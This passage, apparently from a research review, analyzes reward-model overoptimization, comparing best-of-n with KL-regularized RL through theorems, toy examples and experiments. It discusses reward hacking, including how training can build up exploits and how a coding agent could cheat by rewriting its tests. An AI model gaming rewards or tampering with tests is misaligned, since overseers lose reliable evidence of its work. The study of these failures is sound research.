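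Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of gold reward. The optimum's factor is exp(gold/β)·exp(error/β), so under independence gold reward has the same distribution as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that average gold reward then grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided gold reward has no upper bound. Strictly, this requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

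### Best-of-n under heavy-tailed errors

Because best-of-n uses only ranks, it is protected from the size of an error but not from errors that fill the top ranks. Kwa and colleagues analyze a rule that keeps only responses with proxy reward above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n and also depends only on the order of the scores. They assume that the error is independent of gold reward, is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than gold reward. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the responses that pass it returns to the starting model's average. This happens because proxy reward is the sum of gold reward and error, so an extremely high value is most likely due to one enormous error, and an independent error carries no information about quality. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential,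 average gold reward grows without limit.

They then simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536. Gold reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the error had a standard deviation of 1, except in an extreme case where the error had infinite variance. When the error was normal, gold reward rose steadily with n. In five of six combinations with a heavy-tailed error of finite variance, gold reward rose at first and began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000, or 3.6 to 5.9 nats. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest n. With the infinite-variance error, gold reward never rose much above its starting level.

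Best-of-n and KL-regularized training fail under the same kind of error, but best-of-n first improves gold reward over a range of n, and in this model it ends up no worse than the starting model. The low-divergence policies in the theorem can reach an enormous proxy reward without any improvement in gold reward. A gold-reward curve that rises up to best-of-100 is therefore weak evidence about training on the same scores.

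### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. The models were an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

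Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the paper also reports a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the Starling score. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and its probability under Llama was about e^−1,340. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise sampled from Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.026. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence when n is about 1.7 million. By the criterion from the outlier example, the optimum would give this sequence substantial probability only if β were below about 0.002.

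These measurements are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but they can't exclude rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a given one-in-a-million response. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and it measured the probability of one exact string, whereas an exploit with many variants could have a far higher total probability. A light tail doesn't guarantee safety either. Any reward model that scores texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so its scores are light-tailed, as they are in the outlier example. The risk at a given β depends on whether some kind of response has a high enough score for its probability.

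Light-tailed errors that are independent of gold reward can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is that errors depend on gold reward. In one of their examples, gold reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 for responses whose gold reward is within one standard deviation of average, and every other response has no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average gold reward returns to its starting value as selection gets stricter, but a direct calculation gives a limit one standard deviation above that value. Either way, strict selection stops finding the best responses, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward.

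### Regret when size counts

Other papers measure how much gold reward a method loses because the reward model is imperfect. They use regret, the average gold reward of a comparison policy minus that of the method.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that all rewards lie between 0 and R. They write ε² for the mean squared difference between proxy and gold reward on the starting model's responses. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the comparison policy is from the starting model: it is the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of how many times more likely that policy makes them. Once n is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

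R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n.

The C term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The √n term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns can be as high as n·ε². With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the √n term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at n = 10,000.

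With the best choice of n, the regret scales as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n can't do better. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·ε·√C, and that a different selection rule achieves this rate. If the other quantities are around 1 and ε is 0.001, best-of-n has a regret of about 0.01, ten times the achievable 0.001. Best-of-n's regret also scales as ε, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparison policy never makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the starting model does. The regret then depends on that number rather than on C, and C may be much smaller.

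The KL-regularized optimum can also overfit to reward errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Based on that result, the 2025 paper states that the optimum can miss the best achievable rate whatever the value of β. The optimum can multiply a response's probability by a factor approaching exp(R/β), while best-of-n can multiply it by at most n. For R = 1, exp(R/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. A modest change in β can therefore expose the optimum to errors that best-of-n would reach only with an impractical number of samples.

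Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n, though not a KL-regularized policy. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer grade-school math problems, and drew 8,192 responses per problem. Selecting with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, so n was far too large for that reward model. Selecting from the same number of responses with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy by 13.1%.

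### Whether regret keeps growing with n

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reach a different conclusion about large n. They assume a finite set of responses, bounded rewards, and a proxy reward that attains its maximum R on at least one response. Let E be the largest error on any response, p the starting probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and g that of the responses with the highest gold reward. Relative to the best possible policy, they bound the regret of best-of-n by

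E·(1/√p + 1/√g) + R·√(2·log(1 + (1/p − 1)/n)).

As n grows, the term containing n goes to zero and the bound approaches a finite value, whereas the bound of Huang and colleagues grows without limit.

The two results are compatible because Aminian and colleagues fix the task and let n grow, while Huang and colleagues choose the worst task separately for each n. On a fixed task, best-of-n converges to the responses with the highest proxy reward, so its regret converges too. If the task can change with n, there is always one with an error that n samples are just enough to find. In any case, regret can't exceed R when rewards lie between 0 and R. The finite bound may also be uninformative in practice. If the top-scoring responses have a starting probability of one in a million, 1/√p is 1,000, and the bound is below R only if the reward model's largest error anywhere is less than a thousandth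 of R.

Aminian and colleagues also offer an indirect comparison with the KL-regularized optimum by studying soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the optimum. In that limit, their regret bound has an additional term, β·log(1/g), but it replaces E with an exponentially weighted average of the errors. This average is close to the root mean squared error when β is large and approaches E as β goes to zero. The optimum can therefore have a smaller regret bound than best-of-n with unlimited samples when only a few responses have large errors.

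That advantage may be small. In the outlier example with β = 1, if the response scored 50 has a gold reward of 0, the weighted average is 49.9 and E is 50. The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of a moderate n, which is that best-of-1,000 rarely samples the erroneous response. A lower upper bound also doesn't prove lower regret.

Aminian and colleagues used a language model with 1 billion parameters and had another language model judge quality. With a weak reward model, the quality of best-of-n responses fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. This result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that drawing more samples can do harm.

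### Regret when only rank counts

Squared error is an awkward measure for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of scores and ignores their size. In the outlier example, a response with a gold reward of 0 and a score of 50 adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error. Lowering the score to 5.01 cuts that contribution a hundredfold, but best-of-n behaves the same in both cases.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block start from this objection. Block is also an author of the 2025 paper whose conclusion they revisit. They measure reward error by the probability η that proxy and gold reward disagree about which of two responses from the starting model is better, with a tie under only one of them counting as half a disagreement. They measure regret in win rate, using gold reward to decide who wins. Up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n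 is at most

n·η·log(1/η) + the excess of the comparison policy.

The excess is the part of the comparison policy's probability that lies above M times the starting probability, where M = n/log(1/η). It is zero if the comparison policy never makes a response more than M times as likely as the starting model does. With a well-chosen n, the bound falls to roughly √(η·χ²), ignoring a logarithm, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy from the starting model. Sriraman and Block prove that every method that samples from the starting model and scores the results is subject to a lower bound of the same form as their general upper bound, so best-of-n is optimal among these methods up to a logarithmic factor.

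The comparison policy can be the KL-regularized optimum itself. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum's multiplier is at most exp(R/β), so the excess is zero once M reaches that value. The win rate of best-of-n is then at most about n·η·log(1/η) below the optimum's. This bound is useful only if η is small compared with exp(−R/β). Otherwise, the required n makes the bound exceed 1.

The cases in which Huang and colleagues prove best-of-n suboptimal don't carry over to win rate, because they rely on unlikely responses with very high gold reward. Such responses can change an average considerably but hardly affect how often one response beats another. Sriraman and Block conclude that the suboptimality is an artifact of the earlier assumptions rather than a fundamental limitation of best-of-n. They also show that a small squared error doesn't guarantee accurate comparisons between responses,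 or the reverse. Multiplying all scores by ten can make the squared error very large without changing any comparison, while tiny random errors among nearly equal responses can scramble their order even though the squared error stays close to zero.

Which result applies depends on what gold reward is meant to measure. If answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. If quality varies more widely, a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one count as the same loss under win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that a small η can't guarantee a small loss in average reward, so their result doesn't help someone worried about rare but very harmful responses.

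A small η does not guarantee that the KL-regularized optimum performs well, either. Suppose that in the outlier example the erroneous response is the worst of all and the reward model ranks everything else correctly. Then η is two in a million, and the bound on best-of-1,000's loss in win rate is about 0.03, up to the constant factor, whether the erroneous score is 5.01 or 50. At a score of 50 and β = 1, the optimum returns the worst response almost every time, so its win rate is close to zero. Neither the reward model's accuracy on pairs nor a typical best-of-1,000 experiment would reveal whether the score was 5.01 or 50.

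## Why repeated policy updates reach responses that one round of selection misses

Each RL update changes the model that produces the next samples. A response far outside the initial model's effective support can therefore become common after a few dozen updates, provided that earlier updates make it more likely.

### Selection compounds over rounds

Suppose a developer runs best-of-n on the starting model, trains the model to reproduce the resulting distribution exactly, and then runs best-of-n on the trained model. After one round, a response from the trained model falls at or below the starting model's quantile F with probability F^n. The best of n draws from the trained model therefore does so with probability

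(F^n)^n = F^(n²).

Each further round raises this probability to the power n again. After k rounds it is F^(n^k), the same as for the best of n^k samples from the starting model.

Ten rounds of best-of-4 use 40 samples per prompt and give the same policy as best-of-1,048,576, with a KL divergence of 12.9 nats. A single round with all 40 samples would give only 2.7 nats. Each repeated round adds about log n to the divergence, so it grows in proportion to the total number of samples, while in a single round it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

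Sessa and colleagues based their method for imitating best-of-n on this identity. They train the policy to match best-of-n from an "anchor", a recent copy of the policy, and move the anchor forward during training. On a summarization task, they compared this method with training towards best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 from the fixed starting model. The proxy reward leveled off in the runs with a fixed target, and it did so sooner for smaller n. It kept rising in the runs with a moving anchor, which used only best-of-2 or best-of-4 at each stage, and these runs had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Google DeepMind used a version based on best-of-2 to train several of its Gemma open-weight models. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the divergence from the starting model rose linearly during training, as expected from the identity for a steady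 series of rounds.

KL-regularized updates compound in a similar way if the penalty measures divergence from the latest policy. One round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization, where r is the response's reward and β is the penalty coefficient. After k rounds the factor is exp(k·r/β), the same as a single round with β/k. If the penalty always measures divergence from the starting model, the optimum stays the same however many updates the run makes, and repetition affects only whether training reaches it.

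One difficulty with the identity is that exact distillation would have to change the probabilities of responses that nobody has sampled. If the highest-scoring response to a prompt starts with a one-in-a-million probability, five exact rounds of best-of-4 would make it about a thousand times more likely, and ten rounds would raise its probability to 65%. But the chance that it appears among the 20 samples drawn in the first five rounds is only about 0.14%. A real training run can make an unsampled response more likely only by learning from other responses that have something in common with it, on the same prompt or on different ones.

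### Rewards for partial progress

In a hypothetical example, a response can have up to ten features, such as a confident tone, headings, a restatement of the question or a closing summary. Each feature appears independently in 10% of the starting model's responses and adds 1 to the proxy reward. Gold reward also rises by 1 per feature up to six, then falls by 1 for each further feature because the additions crowd out the content. A response with all ten features has a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of 2.

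Best-of-1,000 returns a response with five or six features on 80% of prompts, four on 19%, and seven or more on fewer than 1%. Its average proxy reward is 4.95 and its average gold reward 4.93. A plot of gold reward up to n = 1,000 would show it still rising, since it peaks at around n = 20,000. The starting model combines all ten features in only one response in 10 billion, so an even chance of sampling such a response would take about 7 billion draws.

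The KL-regularized optimum with β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of each feature by e^5, or about 148. Each feature then has a probability of 94%, and all ten occur together in 55% of responses. Average gold reward falls to 2.6. The KL divergence is about 20 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000, which means much of the contrast comes from the amount of optimization. But even with β large enough to lower the KL divergence to 5.9 nats, almost a quarter of the optimum's responses have more than six features.

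Repeated policy updates can reach responses that one round of selection misses, even with few samples per round. Suppose that in each round a developer draws four responses per prompt, keeps the best one, and trains the model until each feature is as common as it was among the winners. Suppose also that the model learns the features separately, so they remain independent.

| Round | Samples per prompt so far | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Responses with all ten features |
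|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 12 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 10% |
| 6 | 24 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 43% |
| 7 | 28 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 90% |

Repeated updates can reach the full combination of features without sampling it at the start. A response with two features beats one with a single feature, so both features become more common, and responses with three or four then turn up often enough to win. Four samples from the current model are enough for each step, even though a thousand samples from the starting model are too few to find the full combination.

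Seven rounds of exact distillation would equal best-of-16,384, whose responses average only about six features. The model in the table reaches 9.9 because it recombines features. If one winning response has headings and another has a closing summary, a model that has learned both separately can produce a response with both. Exact distillation reproduces the winners' distribution, in which nearly all responses soon have about the same number of features, so later rounds have little variation to select from. A neural network probably falls somewhere between exact distillation and the model in the table. Repeated updates can therefore achieve more than the compounding identity implies.

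A sample of 1,000 responses from the starting model would be enough to show that each feature raises the proxy reward. But it would almost certainly contain no response with seven features, so it could not show that gold reward eventually falls.

### One set of weights for all prompts

Best-of-n treats each prompt separately. If one of the 1,000 samples for a prompt contains an exploit, best-of-n may return that sample, but this doesn't affect the responses to other prompts. An RL update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so reinforcing an exploit on one prompt can make it more likely on others.

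Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyze a simplified language model in which this effect is easy to calculate. The model describes each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, by a fixed list of numbers φ. It multiplies these by a single weight vector w, shared by all prompts, to get the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Consider responses of one token. When the model gives response y to prompt x and receives a reward of 1, a policy-gradient step adds

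η·(φ(x, y) − average φ for prompt x)

to w, where η is the step size and the average is over the model's current responses to x. The score of a response y′ to a different prompt x′ then changes by the inner product of this vector with φ(x′, y′). So y′ gains if it shares the properties that set the rewarded response apart from the model's usual responses to x. An update that rewards a closing summary on one prompt can make closing summaries more likely on every prompt where the model represents them similarly.

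This matters most when an exploit is much easier to find on some prompts than on others. Suppose an exploit always gets the highest proxy score, and that it makes up 1% of responses on one prompt in a hundred and one in a million responses on the rest. Best-of-100 returns it on 63% of the susceptible prompts, but those are only about 0.6% of all prompts, so the average gold reward hardly changes. In a training set of 10,000 prompts, 100 are susceptible. A run that draws eight responses per prompt will sample the exploit on about eight of them in its first pass through the data, and can reinforce it there. If the model generalizes from those prompts, the exploit also becomes more likely on the 9,900 prompts where best-of-100 would almost never have returned it.

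An exploit learned on some prompts may not carry over to others. If it depends on something peculiar to the susceptible prompts, the inner product will be close to zero elsewhere and the behavior will stay confined to those prompts. Carry-over can also suppress the exploit, since updates on prompts where similar responses score badly will make it less likely everywhere. How far a behavior spreads depends on how the network represents the prompts, which the scores of best-of-n samples don't reveal.

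### Reward-model accuracy as the policy moves

In the usual setup, the reward model learns from comparisons between responses written by the starting model. All n candidates in a best-of-n experiment come from that same distribution, even if the winner is unusual. During RL, the policy that writes the responses changes, so the reward model scores responses that are increasingly unlike those it was trained on.

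*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses may not fix a reward model's errors on a later policy's responses. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in its data. That compromise is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting model, the reward model would therefore be less accurate on the later policy's responses than it could be.

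The first demonstration uses a toy problem in which each "response" is a point on a plane, the gold reward is a surface with many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Accuracy is the share of pairs of responses from the current policy that the reward model and the gold reward rank in the same order. Accuracy was high at the start and dropped quickly as the policy moved, while gold reward rose at first and then fell.

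In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured the same decline in language models. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts with a variant of GRPO and used a larger model to provide the gold reward. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell toward 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed while proxy reward kept rising. No practical best-of-n experiment could reach that divergence, because n would have to be about e^101.

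Ono and colleagues also tracked how often the reward model put a response on the wrong side of its group's average score, an error that reinforces a response training should have suppressed, or the reverse. These errors became more common during training. They then changed the algorithm to reduce, and sometimes reverse, the influence of responses that a small change to the reward model would move across the average. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the final policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 21% to 60%. With a 3-billion-parameter model it rose only from 89.9% to 91.2%, and with one 1.5-billion-parameter model it didn't rise at all. Smaller reward models also lost accuracy faster, so the severity of the problem depends a lot on the reward model.

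Accuracy can fall even if the reward model scores the new responses as well as the old ones, because a trained policy's responses to a prompt may be so similar that any judge would struggle to rank them. *MetaRM* (2024) describes the decline as a loss of the ability to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. In the ten-feature example, the proxy reward ranks almost all pairs with different scores correctly under the starting model and almost all of them wrongly after seven rounds, although the scoring rule has not changed. Best-of-1,000 would not reveal this, because fewer than one response in 100,000 from the starting model has more than six features.

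Other evidence suggests that unfamiliar responses are a problem in themselves. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model lost accuracy on both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, and that it was more sensitive to changes in the responses than to changes in the prompts. RL on a fixed set of prompts changes only the responses. In an early case, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted score increased during training while the actual game score plummeted.

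If distribution shift causes much of the harm, updating the reward model during training should help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that true reward improved faster when the reward model was continually adapted to the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to produce. On the summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% without new labels.

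The corrected reward model accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a separate single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for standard PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the moving reference point, and 71.7% for the full method, so about two thirds of the improvement required no change to the reward model. The reweighting was also very mild, since a pair of responses that had become e^100 times less likely under the current policy lost only about a tenth of its weight.

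A reward doesn't always become less accurate as the policy is updated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on questions with known answers, using a reward designed to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 responses, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Responses grew longer, but the added length didn't earn more reward. This shows that a policy can change without immediately producing answers that the reward overrates. However, the run was short and used questions with definite answers, so it doesn't show how such a reward would hold up under much more optimization.

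### When rewards give no partial credit

Suppose the ten-feature example instead gave a reward of 1 to responses with all ten features and 0 to all others. The four samples in a round would almost always tie at 0, so selecting among them would teach the model nothing. The model would not improve until it sampled its first complete success, which would take 10 billion samples on average. An RL run would be no more likely to find one than best-of-n with the same total number of draws.

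Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu turn this intuition into upper and lower bounds. In their model, a response consists of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. They assume that some weight vector of length 1 gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token's when all previous tokens are correct. The vectors φ have length at most 1. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise.

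For prompts on which the starting model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a version of policy gradient can reduce the error to ε with roughly

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A query means scoring one response. The term 1/α is the average number of samples needed for one success. At α = 1% it is only 100, so training can easily turn an occasional success into a reliable one. At α = 10^−10 it is 10 billion.

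Over a whole set of prompts, the bound above depends on the prompts where the starting model is weakest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) as the probability of a correct response at the prompt ranked a fraction ε from the bottom. The term 1/Q(ε) then replaces 1/α, up to a maximum of k^N. Suppose the starting model succeeds at least 1% of the time on 95% of prompts and is no better than random guessing on the rest. The bound for reducing the overall error to 6% is small, since 1/Q is at most 100. Reducing the error to 4% requires success on some of the hard prompts, and the bound rises to about k^N/γ².

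They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. It applies to every algorithm that learns from the starting model and outcome rewards, including those that adapt their sampling as they go, so a cleverer version of RL could not avoid this difficulty in the worst case. The paper constructs tasks this hard, but on other tasks the model may carry over much more of what it learns from easy prompts to hard ones.

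With process rewards, the learner can check after each token whether the response is correct so far. The number of queries needed then falls to at most about

(N·k + 1/ε)/γ²,

because the learner can find the right token at one position before moving on to the next. With ten possible tokens and ten positions, the main term falls from 10 billion to 100.

A simulation with 32 possible tokens and 128 positions shows the same contrast. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and at the center of four of them the starting model gave the correct response with a probability below 10^−12. After 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples each, training with outcome rewards had not raised the success rate on any of the four, while training with process rewards had raised their average. The failure with outcome rewards is unsurprising, since about 4 million samples would be very unlikely to include a single success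 on those prompts. Successes on the other clusters did not help, which shows a limit to what shared weights can do, although the clusters had little in common by design.

The same reasoning applies to exploits if "correct response" means any rewarded response and α is the total probability of all the exploit's variants. However, the theorems keep φ fixed, whereas real networks change their internal representations during training. The policy-gradient methods in the main upper bounds also draw some of their samples at random from all possible token sequences, which ordinary RL on language models does not do.

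The theorems cover only all-or-nothing outcome rewards and step-by-step process rewards. A learned reward model usually fits neither case, because it gives one score at the end of a response and that score can take many values. In the ten-feature example, a single final score is enough to guide training because it rises with each feature. Training can therefore build up to an exploit if parts of it raise the score before the whole is in place, even if the score comes only at the end of the response. Padding, flattery and excessive formatting all come in degrees, and a reward model that overrates them probably overrates small amounts too. But if only one exact phrase triggers a quirk in the reward model, part of the phrase doesn't raise the score, so nothing guides the policy toward it.

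Li and Liu (2026) make a similar distinction in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper on what training can add to a model. Some behaviors are rare, but repeated sampling or best-of-n can find them. Others lie behind "barriers", meaning that the model would have to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps to produce them, which takes search, tools or rewards for useful steps. Both categories are defined relative to a given model and sampling budget, and training changes the model. In the ten-feature example with partial credit, the full combination would count as unreachable before training. By the fourth round it makes up more than 1% of responses, and best-of-100 would usually find it.

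Some exploits begin with steps that are also useful for honest work. A coding agent that cheats by rewriting its tests has to find the test file, work out what the tests expect and then overwrite them. Only the last step produces the undeserved reward. But reading the tests also helps the agent solve the task honestly, so training may reinforce the first two steps and make the third more likely.

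What we can conclude from a best-of-n result therefore depends on whether parts of an exploit earn reward on their own. The longest PPO runs in Ackermann and colleagues' main summarization experiments generated 300,000 responses, as many as best-of-1,000 draws for 300 prompts. If an exploit earns reward only when complete and doesn't appear in 300,000 samples from the starting model, a run of that size on similar prompts probably won't find it either, unless training makes it more likely for some other reason. If its parts earn reward separately, its absence from those samples is very weak evidence that the run will miss it.

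## Controlled experiments comparing gold-reward curves

Researchers can measure how closely best-of-n and RL agree by running both against the same reward model and scoring the results with the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and later studies copied their design. In the 2022 experiments, both methods overoptimized, but on very different KL scales and with gold-reward curves of different shapes.

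### Both methods against one reward model

The prompts were a broad mix of instructions from the setting OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The starting model had 1.2 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of these pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

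They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, which used mostly default settings and no KL penalty. Afterwards, they shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero and rescaled gold reward so that one point equaled one standard deviation.

Gold-reward curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and results on a single prompt are erratic. The paper tracks the response selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n increases. At n = 10, the selected response is "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it is a description of a tornado, which has a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it is a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

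### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit average gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d·(α_bon − γ_bon·d)

RL: gold reward = d·(α_RL − γ_RL·log d)

The paper calls the second coefficient β, but this report uses γ to avoid confusion with the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α controls the initial rise and γ controls the eventual decline.

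Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, α_bon − 2γ_bon·d = 0, so the peak is at d = α_bon/(2γ_bon) and its height is α_bon²/(4γ_bon). For RL, α_RL − γ_RL·log d − γ_RL = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α_RL/γ_RL − 1) and its height is γ_RL times that distance.

If u is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, the best-of-n formula becomes 2u − u² and the RL formula becomes u(1 − log u), both as fractions of peak gold reward. The RL curve is flatter around its peak and declines more slowly:

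| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gold reward | RL, share of peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| twice | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

These percentages don't give the position or height of either peak, which depend on coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues give no rule for converting α_bon and γ_bon into α_RL and γ_RL, so drawing the RL curve would require RL data even if the best-of-n curve were known perfectly. The coefficients also respond differently to reward model size. Both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly as the reward model grows, while in RL only γ_RL changes and a single value of α_RL fits every size.

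Small errors in the ratio of the coefficients also matter more for RL, because its peak depends exponentially on that ratio. If α_RL/γ_RL is 3, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 55 nats. If the ratio is 3.3, it peaks at about 100 nats. A 10% increase in α_bon/γ_bon would raise the KL divergence at the best-of-n peak by only 21%.

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula fit the new results, which they call "a true advance prediction". They tested the RL formula by fitting its coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating, but they had not fixed its form in advance. They note that the RL formula probably fails near the starting model, where its slope is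 infinite. Versions with a finite slope there extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common yardstick

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method moves away from the starting model. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas RL steps build on one another, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

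Much of this movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a starting model uses two equally good wordings equally often, and training happens to shift the split to 66% and 34%. Each such choice adds about 0.05 nats, so 200 of them in one response add about 10 nats without changing quality or proxy reward. A targeted change can require very little divergence. Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to 1% of all responses takes about 0.08 nats, less than half the divergence of best-of-2. Gao and colleagues make the same two points in general terms and conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

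Matching the methods by KL divergence is also impossible over most of the range that RL covers. Matching an RL policy at 50 nats would require best-of-n with an n of about 10^22. Extrapolating the best-of-n formula doesn't help. If best-of-n gold reward peaks at 4 nats, the formula predicts that at 50 nats it will be below the starting model's by more than five times the peak gain, whereas the gold reward of an RL run on the same reward model might peak there.

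KL divergence is a much better measure of optimization when comparing runs of the same method. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter starting model with one of 6 billion parameters, the larger model gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with. But the two sizes had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A best-of-n curve from a small model may therefore be more useful for predicting best-of-n results on a larger model than RL results on the small one.

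### Proxy reward as the yardstick

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. This makes sense because both methods optimize proxy reward, and changes in wording that are irrelevant to reward don't affect it.

Early on, RL still has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, so it needs a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. Later, RL peaks at a higher gold reward. A best-of-n experiment would therefore have overestimated RL's early gold reward at a given proxy reward and underestimated its peak.

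Proxy reward is also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody knows what proxy reward an RL run will reach until it has run. Gao and colleagues tried to model proxy reward as a function of KL divergence but couldn't find a satisfactory formula for either best-of-n or RL. Their fits underestimated proxy reward at high divergence.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty of varying strength. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier but did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so its effect was like stopping an unpenalized run sooner. They caution that other training settings could change this result.

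At a given divergence, the penalized runs earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward. The KL-regularized optimum has the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence, so by that measure the penalized runs came closer to it. Best-of-n and a training run could therefore both move closer to that optimum without gaining gold reward.

PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

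### Goodhart effects and extrapolation

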